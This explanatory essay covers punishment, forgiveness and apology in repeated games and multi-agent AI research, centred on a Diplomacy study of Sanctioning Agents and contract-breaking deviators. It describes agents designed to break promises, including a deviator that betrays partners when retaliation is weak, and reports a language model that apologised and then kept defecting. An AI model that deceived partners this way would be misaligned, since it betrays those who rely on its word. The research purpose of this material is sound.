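Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake makes amends. The economist Robert Sugden proposed the strategy in 1986, and Robert Boyd studied it in 1989. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, define it using each player's standing, which is either good or bad. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and recovers it by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player isn't.

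If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it falls into bad standing. In the next round it cooperates while the other player defects, but the other player stays in good standing because it was provoked. Both are then in good standing and return to cooperating, so the mistake leads to exactly one retaliation. A constant defector never recovers its standing and earns only 1 point a round, as it would against ordinary tit-for-tat.

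Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 simulated populations from constant defection, with a temptation payoff of 5.5, and contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of them. Those simulations included slips but no misreadings, which make the rule fail. Suppose player A cooperates but player B sees a defection. B defects in the next round, believing that A deserves it. A has done nothing wrong, so it regards this as a betrayal and defects in the round after, while B considers the matter settled and returns to cooperating. B now sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates again. The two keep alternating, each believing that its own defections are justified punishment and the other's are betrayals.

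Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition as remedies for players' mistakes. Generosity was highly effective against opponents that had not adapted to such mistakes, but contrition restored cooperation faster against opponents that had. Contrition is therefore attractive if one designer controls both sides or if both sides follow a common standard.

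It also requires the player that made the mistake to accept one punishment without retaliating, which a punitive goal may rule out. If any harmful act by a partner triggers an agent's retaliation, the agent will treat a deserved punishment as a new wrong and punish the partner for it (counter-punishment). The trigger therefore has to account for the agent's own previous conduct.

### Letting a third party decide

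Boyd and Mathew's proposal, arbitration tit-for-tat, adds an arbitrator to the contrite rule. A player that sees an unprovoked defection asks the arbitrator what happened. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the player that defected falls into bad standing. Otherwise, the player that complained does. Both sides accept the ruling even if they remember things differently.

A wrong ruling gets an innocent player punished once, but doesn't start a feud, because both players agree on whose turn it is to accept retaliation. When cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, and errors are rare, the arbitrator has to be right about 75% of the time. Even if half of all intended acts of cooperation fail without the player noticing, 90% accuracy is enough. Tossing a coin never works, because the rulings have to depend on what the players did.

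A fee of a tenth of the cost of cooperating made little difference, but when the fee rose to half that cost, players did better to ignore offences than to report them unless accuracy approached 90%. At suitable levels of accuracy, the strategy held up against every simple alternative that Boyd and Mathew tried, though they could not rule out that a more complex one would defeat it.

The arbitrator in this model decides only whether a partner defected. To deal with blame that falls on the wrong party, it would also have to work out who was responsible, which requires records from outside the relationship.

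### Punishments that end

Sometimes nobody can investigate and the parties have only a noisy signal. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter model a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. In the equilibrium that Green and Porter describe, a price below a set level starts a price war of fixed length, after which every member returns to the agreed output.

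Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, and every member can work that out, so each price war punishes cheating that never happened. The members still have to fight it, because cheating would be profitable if low prices did not trigger a price war.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how long such a punishment needs to be. Suppose a monitor that both players can see reports a betrayal with probability *d* after a real one, and with probability *f* after a round in which both cooperated. After any report, both players defect for *k* rounds and then start afresh. If nobody cheats, each player averages 1 + 2/(1 + *fk*) points a round, so each round of punishment leaves a player 2/(1 + *fk*) below its average. Cheating gains 2 points at once and raises the chance of punishment by *d* − *f*. Patient players therefore keep cooperating if

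*k* > 1/(*d* − 2*f*).

With the earlier detection rates of 95% and 2%, punishment has to last longer than 1.1 rounds to deter, so two rounds are enough. The players then average 2.92 points. If punishment lasts ten rounds, they average 2.67, and if it lasts forever, their long-run average falls to 1.

With a monitor that catches half of betrayals and raises a false alarm in 20% of honest rounds, punishment has to last 11 rounds to deter betrayal, and the average falls to about 1.6 points. If the false-alarm rate is half the detection rate or more, no length of punishment will be enough. A harsher punishment might work, but honest players would suffer it every time the monitor raised a false alarm.

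### Apology at a price

An apology lets a party that defected by mistake show that it is honest, but a deliberate cheat can apologise too. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) modelled this in a population of 100 players who could agree to cooperate before a series of rounds. Cooperating took 1 point from a player and gave its partner 2. A player that broke the agreement had to give its partner 4 points in compensation, and the agreement ended. Players copied others that scored well, so successful strategies spread.

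When players couldn't apologize, the most successful strategy was to propose an agreement, keep it, and defect in all remaining rounds once the other player broke it. Players who defected after a breach did better than those who stopped playing, and players cooperated more overall than when they couldn't make agreements. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge, but it is mild because defecting in their game only withholds a benefit.

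They then let players who had defected pay their partner a fee as an apology, after which the agreement continued. When the fee was below 1 point, the cost of cooperating, cheats took over. They defected and apologised in round after round because they lost fewer points that way than by cooperating. Cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had sustained. With a fee above 1 point, cheats lost this advantage, and honest players who apologised for their slips and forgave others did best. They were most successful when the fee was between 1 and 4 points, more than the cost of cooperating but less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. With errors in 10% of moves, they remained ahead until the fee reached about 7 points, when revenge became the better strategy again.

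Players who demanded a larger apology than they were willing to offer always did badly. An apology that required no sacrifice worked no better than forgiving without one, which helped only when the benefits of cooperation were large compared with what players gave up to cooperate. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, an evolutionary model of guilt, finds that an apology can also work if it is impossible to fake, or if it requires some sacrifice and is somewhat hard to fake.

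Language models apologise easily, so a designer cannot rely on their apologies. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Apology to Action* that Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited and then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. When only one side had defected, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3. Compensation may therefore not be enough to restore cooperation, even between two copies of the same model.

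### How much forgiveness is safe

Forgiveness limits feuds but also makes a player easier to exploit. The table shows both effects at the standard payoffs. The first column of figures is for two players with the same rule who each slip in 1% of rounds. The second gives the long-run score of a constant defector when there are no slips.

| Rule | Points per round against itself | Constant defector's points per round | After one misreading |
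|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | about 1 | 1 | Cooperation ends for good |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | Feud until another error |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | Two retaliations on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | Feud until another error |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 3 | Recovers within three rounds |

Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. If both players use Pavlov, then after a slip or a misreading they both defect once and cooperate again. But Pavlov also returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. Its average of 3 is the same as a cooperative partner earns, so Pavlov doesn't deter constant defection at these payoffs.

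The safe amount of forgiveness depends heavily on the temptation to cheat. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the agent can forgive only a sixth of defections under Molander's formula. If it falls to 3.5, the agent can forgive four fifths. An agent that handles both small favours and large payments should therefore forgive less often when more is at stake, even though a mistaken punishment also does more harm in those cases.

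Frequent errors make it harder to choose how much to forgive. They create more false grounds for retaliation, so players need to forgive more. But they also reduce what honest players earn, which makes cheating comparatively more attractive. In Boyd and Mathew's model, the largest share of defections that players can forgive while still resisting constant defectors falls from about 60% when errors are rare to under 40% when they are common. When a move is as likely to go wrong as not, it carries no information about the other player's intentions, and the best reply is to defect every time. Better monitoring or a competent arbitrator would then help more than any change to *g*.

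Which rule earns more also depends on the mix of partners. With a 1% slip rate, generous tit-for-tat earns about 0.7 points a round more than the strict version when each plays its own kind, but about 0.3 points less against a constant defector. A designer choosing one rule for all its agents would prefer the generous one unless constant defectors made up more than roughly two thirds of the parties they met. The share of defectors may not stay fixed, however, because generosity more than doubles what a constant defector earns. Borufsen's tournament program partly addressed this problem by reviewing its opponent's record every 25 turns and no longer cooperating if the opponent seemed random or defected too often.

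## The Diplomacy experiment with agents that turn on contract breakers

Grim trigger does badly in noisy games because one misreading ends cooperation for good. The Sanctioning Agent, which Kramár and colleagues built for Diplomacy in a 2022 study, is just as unforgiving but did much better, partly because their version of the game leaves nothing to misread. Researchers have since tried other designs, including agents that learn when to punish, but the Sanctioning Agent is still the clearest case of a punitive goal that researchers designed and measured against a milder alternative.

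### The game and the program underneath

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe before the First World War. Thirty-four of its provinces are supply centres, each of which can maintain one army or fleet, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support from a second unit to dislodge a lone defender, and that unit can belong to another player. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. There are no dice, and players can break any promise they have made. A player who trusts a neighbour can leave their shared border empty and use those units elsewhere, but the neighbour may then invade.

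In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained a program that plays without communicating, and all the negotiating agents are derived from it. The program first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. Training produced a policy network, which suggests plausible moves, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. A winner scores 1 and everyone else 0, but if time runs out, the survivors share the point. The seven players' chances therefore add up to 1, and seven identical players would each win about 14.3% of games.

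### How two programs reach an agreement

A player can have anywhere from 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders in a turn, and a contract rules some of them out. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to player *i*, a contract between *i* and *j* is a pair *D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ is the subset of *A*ᵢ that *i* may still use and *R*ⱼ is the same for *j*. The contract covers only the next turn, and *i* breaches it by taking any action outside *R*ᵢ.

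Kramár and colleagues tested two protocols for making contracts. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace, which takes effect if both players propose it. Neither player may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help a third player do so. An agent can be at peace with several players at once. To decide whether to propose peace, it simulates the next turn with and without the contract and compares its average chance of winning in each case.

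The Propose-Choose protocol uses contracts that specify every order both sides will give. Each agent proposes one contract to each of the other six, then picks one of the contracts it has sent or received. Two agents have a deal only if they both pick the same contract, so an agent can have only one partner per turn. An offer that mostly benefits its author therefore tends to lose to a fairer one from a rival.

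The agents rank these contracts using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two sides' gains over what each could expect without the deal. Suppose each side would have a 15% chance of winning without a contract. A contract that raises their chances to 21% and 16% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 18% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The second ranks higher although it adds less in total. The program also simulates rounds of bargaining with other players, since a side that could get a good deal elsewhere has less to lose by refusing.

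The Baseline Negotiator keeps all its contracts and assumes that its partners will too. In games against silent programs, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. By those ratios, one silent player facing six negotiators would win about 6.3% of games under Propose-Choose and 9.7% under Mutual Proposal.

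### What breaking a contract earns

Unlike the silent program, a Baseline Negotiator can be betrayed. Kramár and colleagues built several agents that break contracts and two that respond when others do.

| Agent | What it does with its own contracts | What it does after a partner's breach |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them | Carries on as before |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores them when choosing a move | Carries on as before |
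| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects to gain | Carries on as before |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps them until a good moment, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | Carries on as before |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them | Refuses all further contracts with that player |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them | Also tries to lower that player's chance of winning |

A Simple Deviator signs contracts as a Baseline Negotiator would and then picks its move as if it had signed nothing, so it sometimes keeps a contract by chance. A Conditional Deviator simulates the next turn assuming its partner will keep the contract. It then compares its best move overall with its best move within the contract, and breaks the contract if the first has even a slightly higher estimated value.

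The researchers tested every mix of deviators and Baseline Negotiators, from one against six to six against one, over 10,000 games. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than Baseline Negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often. If a lone deviator won three times as often as each of its six honest opponents, it would win a third of its games and each opponent would win about 11%. Honest negotiators therefore beat agents that don't negotiate but lose badly to agents that negotiate and lie.

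### Refusing and retaliating

Both defensive agents act like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. The Binary Negotiator then refuses to deal with that player for the rest of the game, while the Sanctioning Agent ranks its moves by *V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ, with α = 1. According to the paper, neither agent ever reaches another agreement with the deviator, so they differ in that the Sanctioning Agent also actively tries to harm the deviator.

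Neither agent reacts to a breach against another player. A deviator that cheats one partner turns only that partner against it, and the other five players will still sign contracts with it.

Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose between two actions after a breach. Action A would give the agent a 0.20 chance of winning and the deviator a 0.30 chance. Action B would give the agent a 0.15 chance and the deviator a 0.10 chance. A scores 0.20 − 0.30α and B scores 0.15 − 0.10α, so the agent chooses B over A once α exceeds 0.25. At α = 1, A scores −0.10 and B scores 0.05.

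The other five players benefit most. Their combined chance of winning is 0.50 under A and 0.75 under B, and they gain both the 0.05 that the Sanctioning Agent gives up and the 0.20 that it takes from the deviator. Punishment in the public goods game destroys tokens, but in Diplomacy it redistributes a fixed total, and the punisher may receive none of what the deviator loses.

With two deviators, *j* and *k*, the score is *V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ − α*V*ₖ, so the agent gains nothing by helping one of them against the other. Oddly, the punitive goal loses its effect as the list of enemies grows. If all six opponents have cheated the agent, their chances add up to 1 − *V*ᵢ, and its score becomes

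*V*ᵢ − α(1 − *V*ᵢ) = (1 + α)*V*ᵢ − α,

which is highest when *V*ᵢ is highest. An agent with a grudge against everybody chooses the same moves as an agent with a grudge against nobody, except that it has no one left to sign contracts with. The same thing happens when only the agent and one deviator can still win, because hurting the deviator is then the same as helping itself. The punitive goal makes a difference only while there are bystanders who could benefit.

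After the switch, a Sanctioning Agent under Propose-Choose uses the new score to choose among proposed contracts, but still uses the old one to draft its own proposals. It may therefore offer a third party a contract that it would rank lower under the new score.

Both defences helped against Conditional Deviators. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and beat them in some mixes of players, but deviators could still do better when few players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better than Binary Negotiators. When they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent.

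These games show how badly retaliation hurts a player that does not anticipate it, but not whether the prospect of retaliation would deter a player from breaking contracts. A Conditional Deviator does not account for retaliation, because it simulates only one turn ahead and then relies on a value network trained on games without contracts or grudges. It breaks a contract for a slight gain, usually early on, and faces an unexpected enemy for the rest of the game. Testing deterrence required a deviator that could adapt.

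### A deviator that waits

The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until two conditions hold in the same turn, and then becomes a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. First, the immediate gain from cheating, φ, must exceed a threshold. This gain is the estimated value of the agent's best move minus that of its best move within its contracts. Second, ψ, a measure of how much its opponents' retaliation could hurt it, must be below another threshold.

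To calculate ψ, the agent finds its strongest current contract partner and takes the smaller of two numbers: that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the players outside the pair. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance, its strongest partner has 25%, and the others share 55%. Then ψ is 0.25, and cheating is dangerous. If the agent has 70%, the partner 6% and the others 24%, ψ is 0.06, because the partner is too weak to do much damage. If the agent has 45%, the partner 50% and the others 5%, ψ is only 0.05 despite the partner's strength. That partner already has good reason to attack its only serious rival, so a grudge would hardly change its behaviour.

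Kramár and colleagues tested a grid of values for the two thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games at each setting with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. These results are from the best settings.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
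| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The remaining advantage is tiny. Winning 1.7% more often than each opponent means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. By comparison, the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators it played against. This large reduction is the study's best evidence that a punitive goal can deter contract breaking.

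The 99.8% is a share of contracts, not of games, so a small share of broken contracts can affect a larger share of games. A player that signed one contract a turn for 100 turns and broke 0.3% of them would break 0.3 contracts per game on average. The paper says that few games include a betrayal. An agent that wins 53.1% of the games in which it cheats, but only 14.5% of all its games, can be cheating in at most about 27% of its games. Its partners could still lose a game because of one broken contract, even though it keeps nearly all of them.

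The Learned Deviator tends to cheat when it is far ahead or when only two players are still in contention, and it might have won nearly as often from those positions by keeping its word. So the 53% does not mean that cheating raises an agent's chance of winning from one in seven to one in two. The increase of about 0.2 percentage points across all games is a better measure of how much cheating helped.

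The timing resembles that of human players, who sometimes keep their promises in Diplomacy until one decisive betrayal late in the game. *Vote-Left* (2026) partly explains why. It analyses The Traitors, a game in which players vote to banish one another, and proposes a voting rule under which everyone votes against any player who breaks it. The threat works when another vote is still to come, but it cannot deter a deviation that decides the game before then.

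The Learned Deviator usually cheats sooner than that. On average, 19 turns remained under Mutual Proposal and 17 under Propose-Choose, so the Sanctioning Agents had time to retaliate. They either lacked the strength to do so or were already attacking as hard as they could. Raising α would probably have achieved little in those positions, because it would have made the agents more willing to hurt the deviator without giving them more armies.

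A more capable opponent might also gain more than 1.7%, because the search adjusted only the two numbers that determine when the agent starts cheating. Anthony and colleagues found that programs built to exploit their silent agents won up to 48% of games against six copies of one of them. Those exploits didn't involve contracts, but they suggest that the underlying program has weaknesses that a deviator with more freedom could use.

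### How much shunning achieves by itself

Bachrach and Kramár built a harsher response because they consider shunning "a mild reaction". The results for silent players suggest that shunning can be quite severe. If all six opponents refused to deal with a player from the first turn, that player would be in the same position as the one silent program among six negotiators. Its share of wins would fall from 14.3% to about 6.3% under Propose-Choose and to 9.7% under Mutual Proposal.

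A deviator facing Binary Negotiators loses less than this, because it keeps what it gained from each betrayal and is shunned only by the players it has betrayed. Much of the deterrent's weakness could therefore come from victims not warning other players, rather than from the mildness of shunning. If Binary Negotiators told one another about breaches, a deviator would lose all six partners after cheating one. DeepMind's experiment has no such agent, so it compares shunning by victims alone with attacks by victims alone.

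A defender also gives up less by shunning, since it loses only its contracts with a player that has already broken one. A Sanctioning Agent at α = 1, by contrast, will accept almost any reduction in its own chance of winning if the deviator's chance falls by more.

Shunning therefore provides a good part of the protection against Conditional Deviators, and active harm adds to it. The study doesn't show how the two compare as deterrents, because Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator only against Sanctioning Agents. A version tuned against six Binary Negotiators would presumably cheat earlier and more often, since late in the game a player has few future contracts to lose. If that version still honoured 98% of its contracts and gained only slightly more by breaking the rest, most designers would have little reason to give an agent a wish to harm anyone. The case for the Sanctioning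 Agent would be much stronger if the figure were only 60%.

The missing experiment would be simple to run, since both agents already exist. It could also test values of α between 0 and 1. A Sanctioning Agent with α = 0 that still refused contracts would be a Binary Negotiator, so the two defences are the ends of a scale. A small α might deter contract breaking nearly as well as a large one.

### Why sanctioning may not last

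A population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, meaning that an individual agent can still gain a little by changing its behaviour. It could learn to make the same late betrayals as the Learned Deviator, which earns a small profit from them. It could also learn to stop retaliating, because retaliation harms its own position.

While everybody keeps their contracts, a Sanctioning Agent and a Baseline Negotiator behave identically and win equally often, so Sanctioning Agents could gradually become rarer without anyone doing worse. If deviators then appear, the remaining Sanctioning Agents reduce their own chances of winning in order to hurt them, and players who do nothing share the benefit, as the bystanders did in the example above. The burden increases with the number of deviators. Kramár and colleagues contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a fully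 stable cooperative equilibrium, and suggest that playing many games against the same opponents might help.

A marketplace simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) had the same free-rider problem. Costly sanctions ranked last among the mechanisms it compared over 200 rounds, because self-interested agents left the sanctioning to others.

A designer can prevent this erosion by making the punitive goal impossible for the agent to unlearn, as DeepMind did in its main experiments. That works if one designer controls the whole population. But when each agent has a different owner, every owner would prefer to leave the punishing to someone else's agent, and an owner who replaces a Sanctioning Agent with a Baseline Negotiator loses nothing until the next betrayal.

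### Conditions that favour the Sanctioning Agent

The agents in this experiment never mistake an honest move for a breach, because their contracts list the permitted actions and everyone can see the moves. Breaches are much harder to identify in ordinary Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), language models negotiate in plain text, and a judge model finds and classifies their promises. If a message could contain several promises, the paper counts the one the judge is most confident about. A broken promise can be a direct violation, an indirect one or a failure to act.

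A Sanctioning Agent in that setting would have to begin a permanent attack based on such a judgement. None of DeepMind's agents uses anything like the forgiving strategies that game theorists devised for noisy games.

The experiment gives no evidence about the value of forgiveness because none of its deviators can reform. Once the Learned Deviator starts cheating, it keeps cheating whenever it expects to gain, until the game ends, so forgiving it would only give it another chance to cheat. A deviator that cheated once and then kept its word would be a fairer test of permanent punishment. The Sanctioning Agent also responds the same way to a minor incursion and a decisive attack. The method in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead scales a fine to the severity of the defection and makes punishment less likely if earlier fines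 have not reduced defections.

Agents stop retaliating against a contract breaker when the game ends, so the study cannot show what would happen if the same agents met again. Repeated games might strengthen deterrence near the end of each game, where it was weakest. The designer would also have to decide whether agents should retaliate for a betrayal in an earlier game.

The policy and value networks stay fixed throughout. Because the value network was trained on games without communication and isn't updated, its estimates of who will win don't account for future contracts or other players' grudges. The punitive goal is a formula the agent uses to compare moves, and punishing other players doesn't change either network. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if an agent kept learning while it punished.

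The experiment's definition of a breach rules out feuds. A Sanctioning Agent never breaks its own contracts, and attacking a player with whom it has no contract is not a breach. Its retaliation therefore cannot trigger another agent's punitive goal, however much damage it does. All seven players were programs, and the deviators kept playing to win after they were attacked. A human player who had broken one promise and then been attacked for twenty turns might well see the attacks as a new wrong and retaliate.

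## Agents that learn to punish

DeepMind's researchers wrote the Sanctioning Agent's retaliation formula by hand. In most other work on punishment between artificial agents, researchers supply a way to punish, such as a fine, and the agents learn whether to use it. The usual technique is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. Each begins by acting at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. In the simplest version, independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment.

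### Why independent learners stop cooperating

Two independent learners that start the repeated prisoner's dilemma by moving at random will average 1.5 points when they cooperate and 3 when they defect. Neither agent's move affects what the other does next, so both learn to defect. Once both defect, neither gains by cooperating again. Both would do better with tit-for-tat, but a learner discovers its value only by playing a partner that already responds to the learner's moves.

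Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this under conditions that favored cooperation. Their learners remembered the previous round, which is enough to represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov. Each game started as if both players had just cooperated and lasted 20 rounds on average. The learners still cooperated reliably only when the temptation payoff was so low that defecting had no advantage even in a single round. People often come to cooperate at payoffs where these programs failed.

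Evolving populations also do better than pairs of learners. A few tit-for-tat mutants among defectors lose one round to each defector but earn a lot by cooperating with one another, so they can spread. A learner whose only partner defects can't make those gains.

### A switch that turns itself off

Lerer and Peysakhovich, who worked at Facebook, got around this problem by training cooperation and defection separately and writing a rule for switching between them. Their agent practises against copies of itself before it meets a partner. It learns a cooperative policy by receiving the sum of both players' points as its reward, and a selfish policy by receiving only its own. In the game itself, it follows these steps:

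1. It starts with the cooperative policy and a running total of zero.
2. After each of the partner's moves, it checks whether the cooperative policy would have chosen the same one. If not, it simulates the game many times from each of the two moves, assuming that both sides cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds this gain to the running total and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
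4. Once the total passes the threshold, it runs more simulations to find how many turns of selfish play would take more from the partner than the total multiplied by a factor above 1.
5. It plays selfishly for that many turns, resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

If a partner has gained 4 points and the factor is 1.5, the punishment has to remove more than 6 points. If each selfish turn takes half a point from the partner, the punishment lasts 13 turns.

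This agent's objective changes after a wrong, but it never rewards the agent for the partner's loss. The weight on the partner's points drops from +1 to 0, then returns to +1. In DeepMind's Sanctioning Agent, the weight on the deviator's chance of winning drops from 0 to −1 and stays there.

The main test was Coins, a game on a five-by-five board that lasts about 500 steps. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Punishing means taking coins of both colours, so the punisher earns points by doing it. The researchers compared the switching agent with its two component policies and with a version of grim trigger. This version became permanently selfish if its partner's move ever differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have made.

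| Agent | Score against a copy of itself | Partner's score if the partner cooperates | Partner's score if the partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| Switching agent | 63 | 65 | 32 |

A partner that cheats the switching agent halves its own score, while one that cheats the cooperative agent gains 41 points. Grim trigger does as badly as constant selfishness, even against itself, because there are often several equally good routes to a coin and it treats any route other than the one it would have chosen as a betrayal. The switching agent instead adds up how much its partner has gained, so a harmless detour does not change the total.

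Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner against each fixed agent. It learned to exploit the cooperative agent but to cooperate with the switching agent, and both sides earned more as a result. This is good evidence of deterrence, because the learner was free to find any way of cheating that increased its reward. However, the evidence comes from one game. The researchers tried the same test in a version of the video game Pong, but training was too unstable to give a result.

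The method needs a simulator of the game and knowledge of what the partner values. Errors also accumulate in its running total, so if the agent slightly overestimates a partner's gains every turn, an honest partner will eventually cross the threshold. Raising the threshold postpones that but lets a cheat take more before each punishment. Because the agent always returns to cooperation, a constant defector can exploit it again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

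### What makes a learner pay to punish

In Coins, punishing increases the punisher's own reward. When punishing only lowers that reward, a learning agent tends to stop doing it, so researchers have had to give agents a motive to punish.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used envy. Five agents gathered apples worth 1 point each and could fire a beam that cost the user 1 point and the target 50. An envious agent lost some of its own reward whenever others were ahead of it:

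*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (5/4) Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0),

where *r* stands for recent reward and 5 is the strength of envy that worked best. If one neighbour is 8 points ahead, the envious agent loses 10 points of subjective reward. A single fine wipes out the neighbour's lead and costs 1 point, so envy makes fining attractive.

In a game called Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped. Ordinary independent learners stripped the orchard. A single envious agent among the five prevented this by fining those who took too much. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. A fine discourages gathering apples but doesn't teach the target to clean. Guilt, a dislike of being ahead, worked better. With five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned.

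Envy resembles a punitive goal, but an envious agent punishes others for being ahead, even if they are innocent and merely lucky. In Harvest, the agents in the lead were usually the ones overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues also ran a two-player game in which one player began with twice as many apples through no action of its own. The other player could press a button to remove the richer player's uncollected apples, but gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, and ordinary learners did not.

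Another possible motive for punishing is a bounty. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed eight agents at a time in a field of berries worth 4 points each. When one agent fired a beam at another, the agent that fired lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had broken a rule about which berries to eat, the agent that fired also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

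In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether a bounty was necessary. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. The bounty for punishing a defector was 7 points under one scheme, which left the punisher with a net loss of 3, and 12 points under the other, a net gain of 2.

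Agents also had public reputations, which rose by 2 when they punished a defector and fell by 3 when they punished a cooperator. Some populations could use these reputations to choose their partners. This did not let punishers attract good partners and recover what they had lost by punishing, although in theory it should have. With the 7-point bounty, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, whether or not its agents could choose partners. With the 12-point bounty, every population learned to cooperate.

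Each study fixes in advance how much an agent loses by punishing. An agent with a punitive goal would accept that loss if α times the target's loss exceeded it. The table gives the smallest α that would be enough without any other motive, and includes the adaptive method that Tang and colleagues published in May 2026.

| Study | Punisher pays | Target loses | α must exceed | Motive or rule supplied |
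|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | Envy |
| Köster and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 0.57 | Bounty of 35 for a rule breaker |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 10 | 3 | 3.33 | Bounty of 7 or 12 for a defector |
| Tang and colleagues, Coins | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Automatic fine |

With DeepMind's weight of 1, agents would punish readily in the first two games and not at all in the third. Whether a punitive goal leads to any punishment therefore depends heavily on a number that the experimenter picks. Fixing how much reward an agent gives up to punish also removes what makes punitive goals hard to predict. These agents can learn when to fire the beam, but they have few opportunities to find a way to hurt someone that is crueller or sacrifices less reward.

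### Learning which acts to punish

In Köster and colleagues' game, one colour of berry is poisonous. Starting a hundred steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats is worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to work out which one caused the drop. Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison.

The researchers then added a taboo. Any agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the others in a different colour, and they could collect the bounty by punishing it. The punishment came soon after the mistake, and agents learned to avoid the berry. Once they had, the group earned more than it did without the rule, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

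In a third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. This pointless rule raised the group's earnings further during the middle of training. Agents could practise punishing twice as many kinds of offence, and chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skills whatever the offence. They learned to punish well sooner, so others learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry. Later in training, agents in this condition ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though two kinds were forbidden instead of one.

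The result depends on agents enforcing whatever rule the environment marks as broken. They had no way to tell the useful rule from the pointless one, and would have learned to enforce a harmful rule for the same reward. The marks were also always correct, so an agent never had to judge whether an offence had taken place, although it could miss its target or hit a bystander.

The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn what to punish from a public record instead of following a ready-made rule. The record shows who punished whom, and when someone could have punished but didn't. Each agent uses it to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent receives a small internal reward for punishing in line with the prediction, and a penalty twice as large for punishing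 against it. A first punishment freezes the target for 25 steps. A second soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points.

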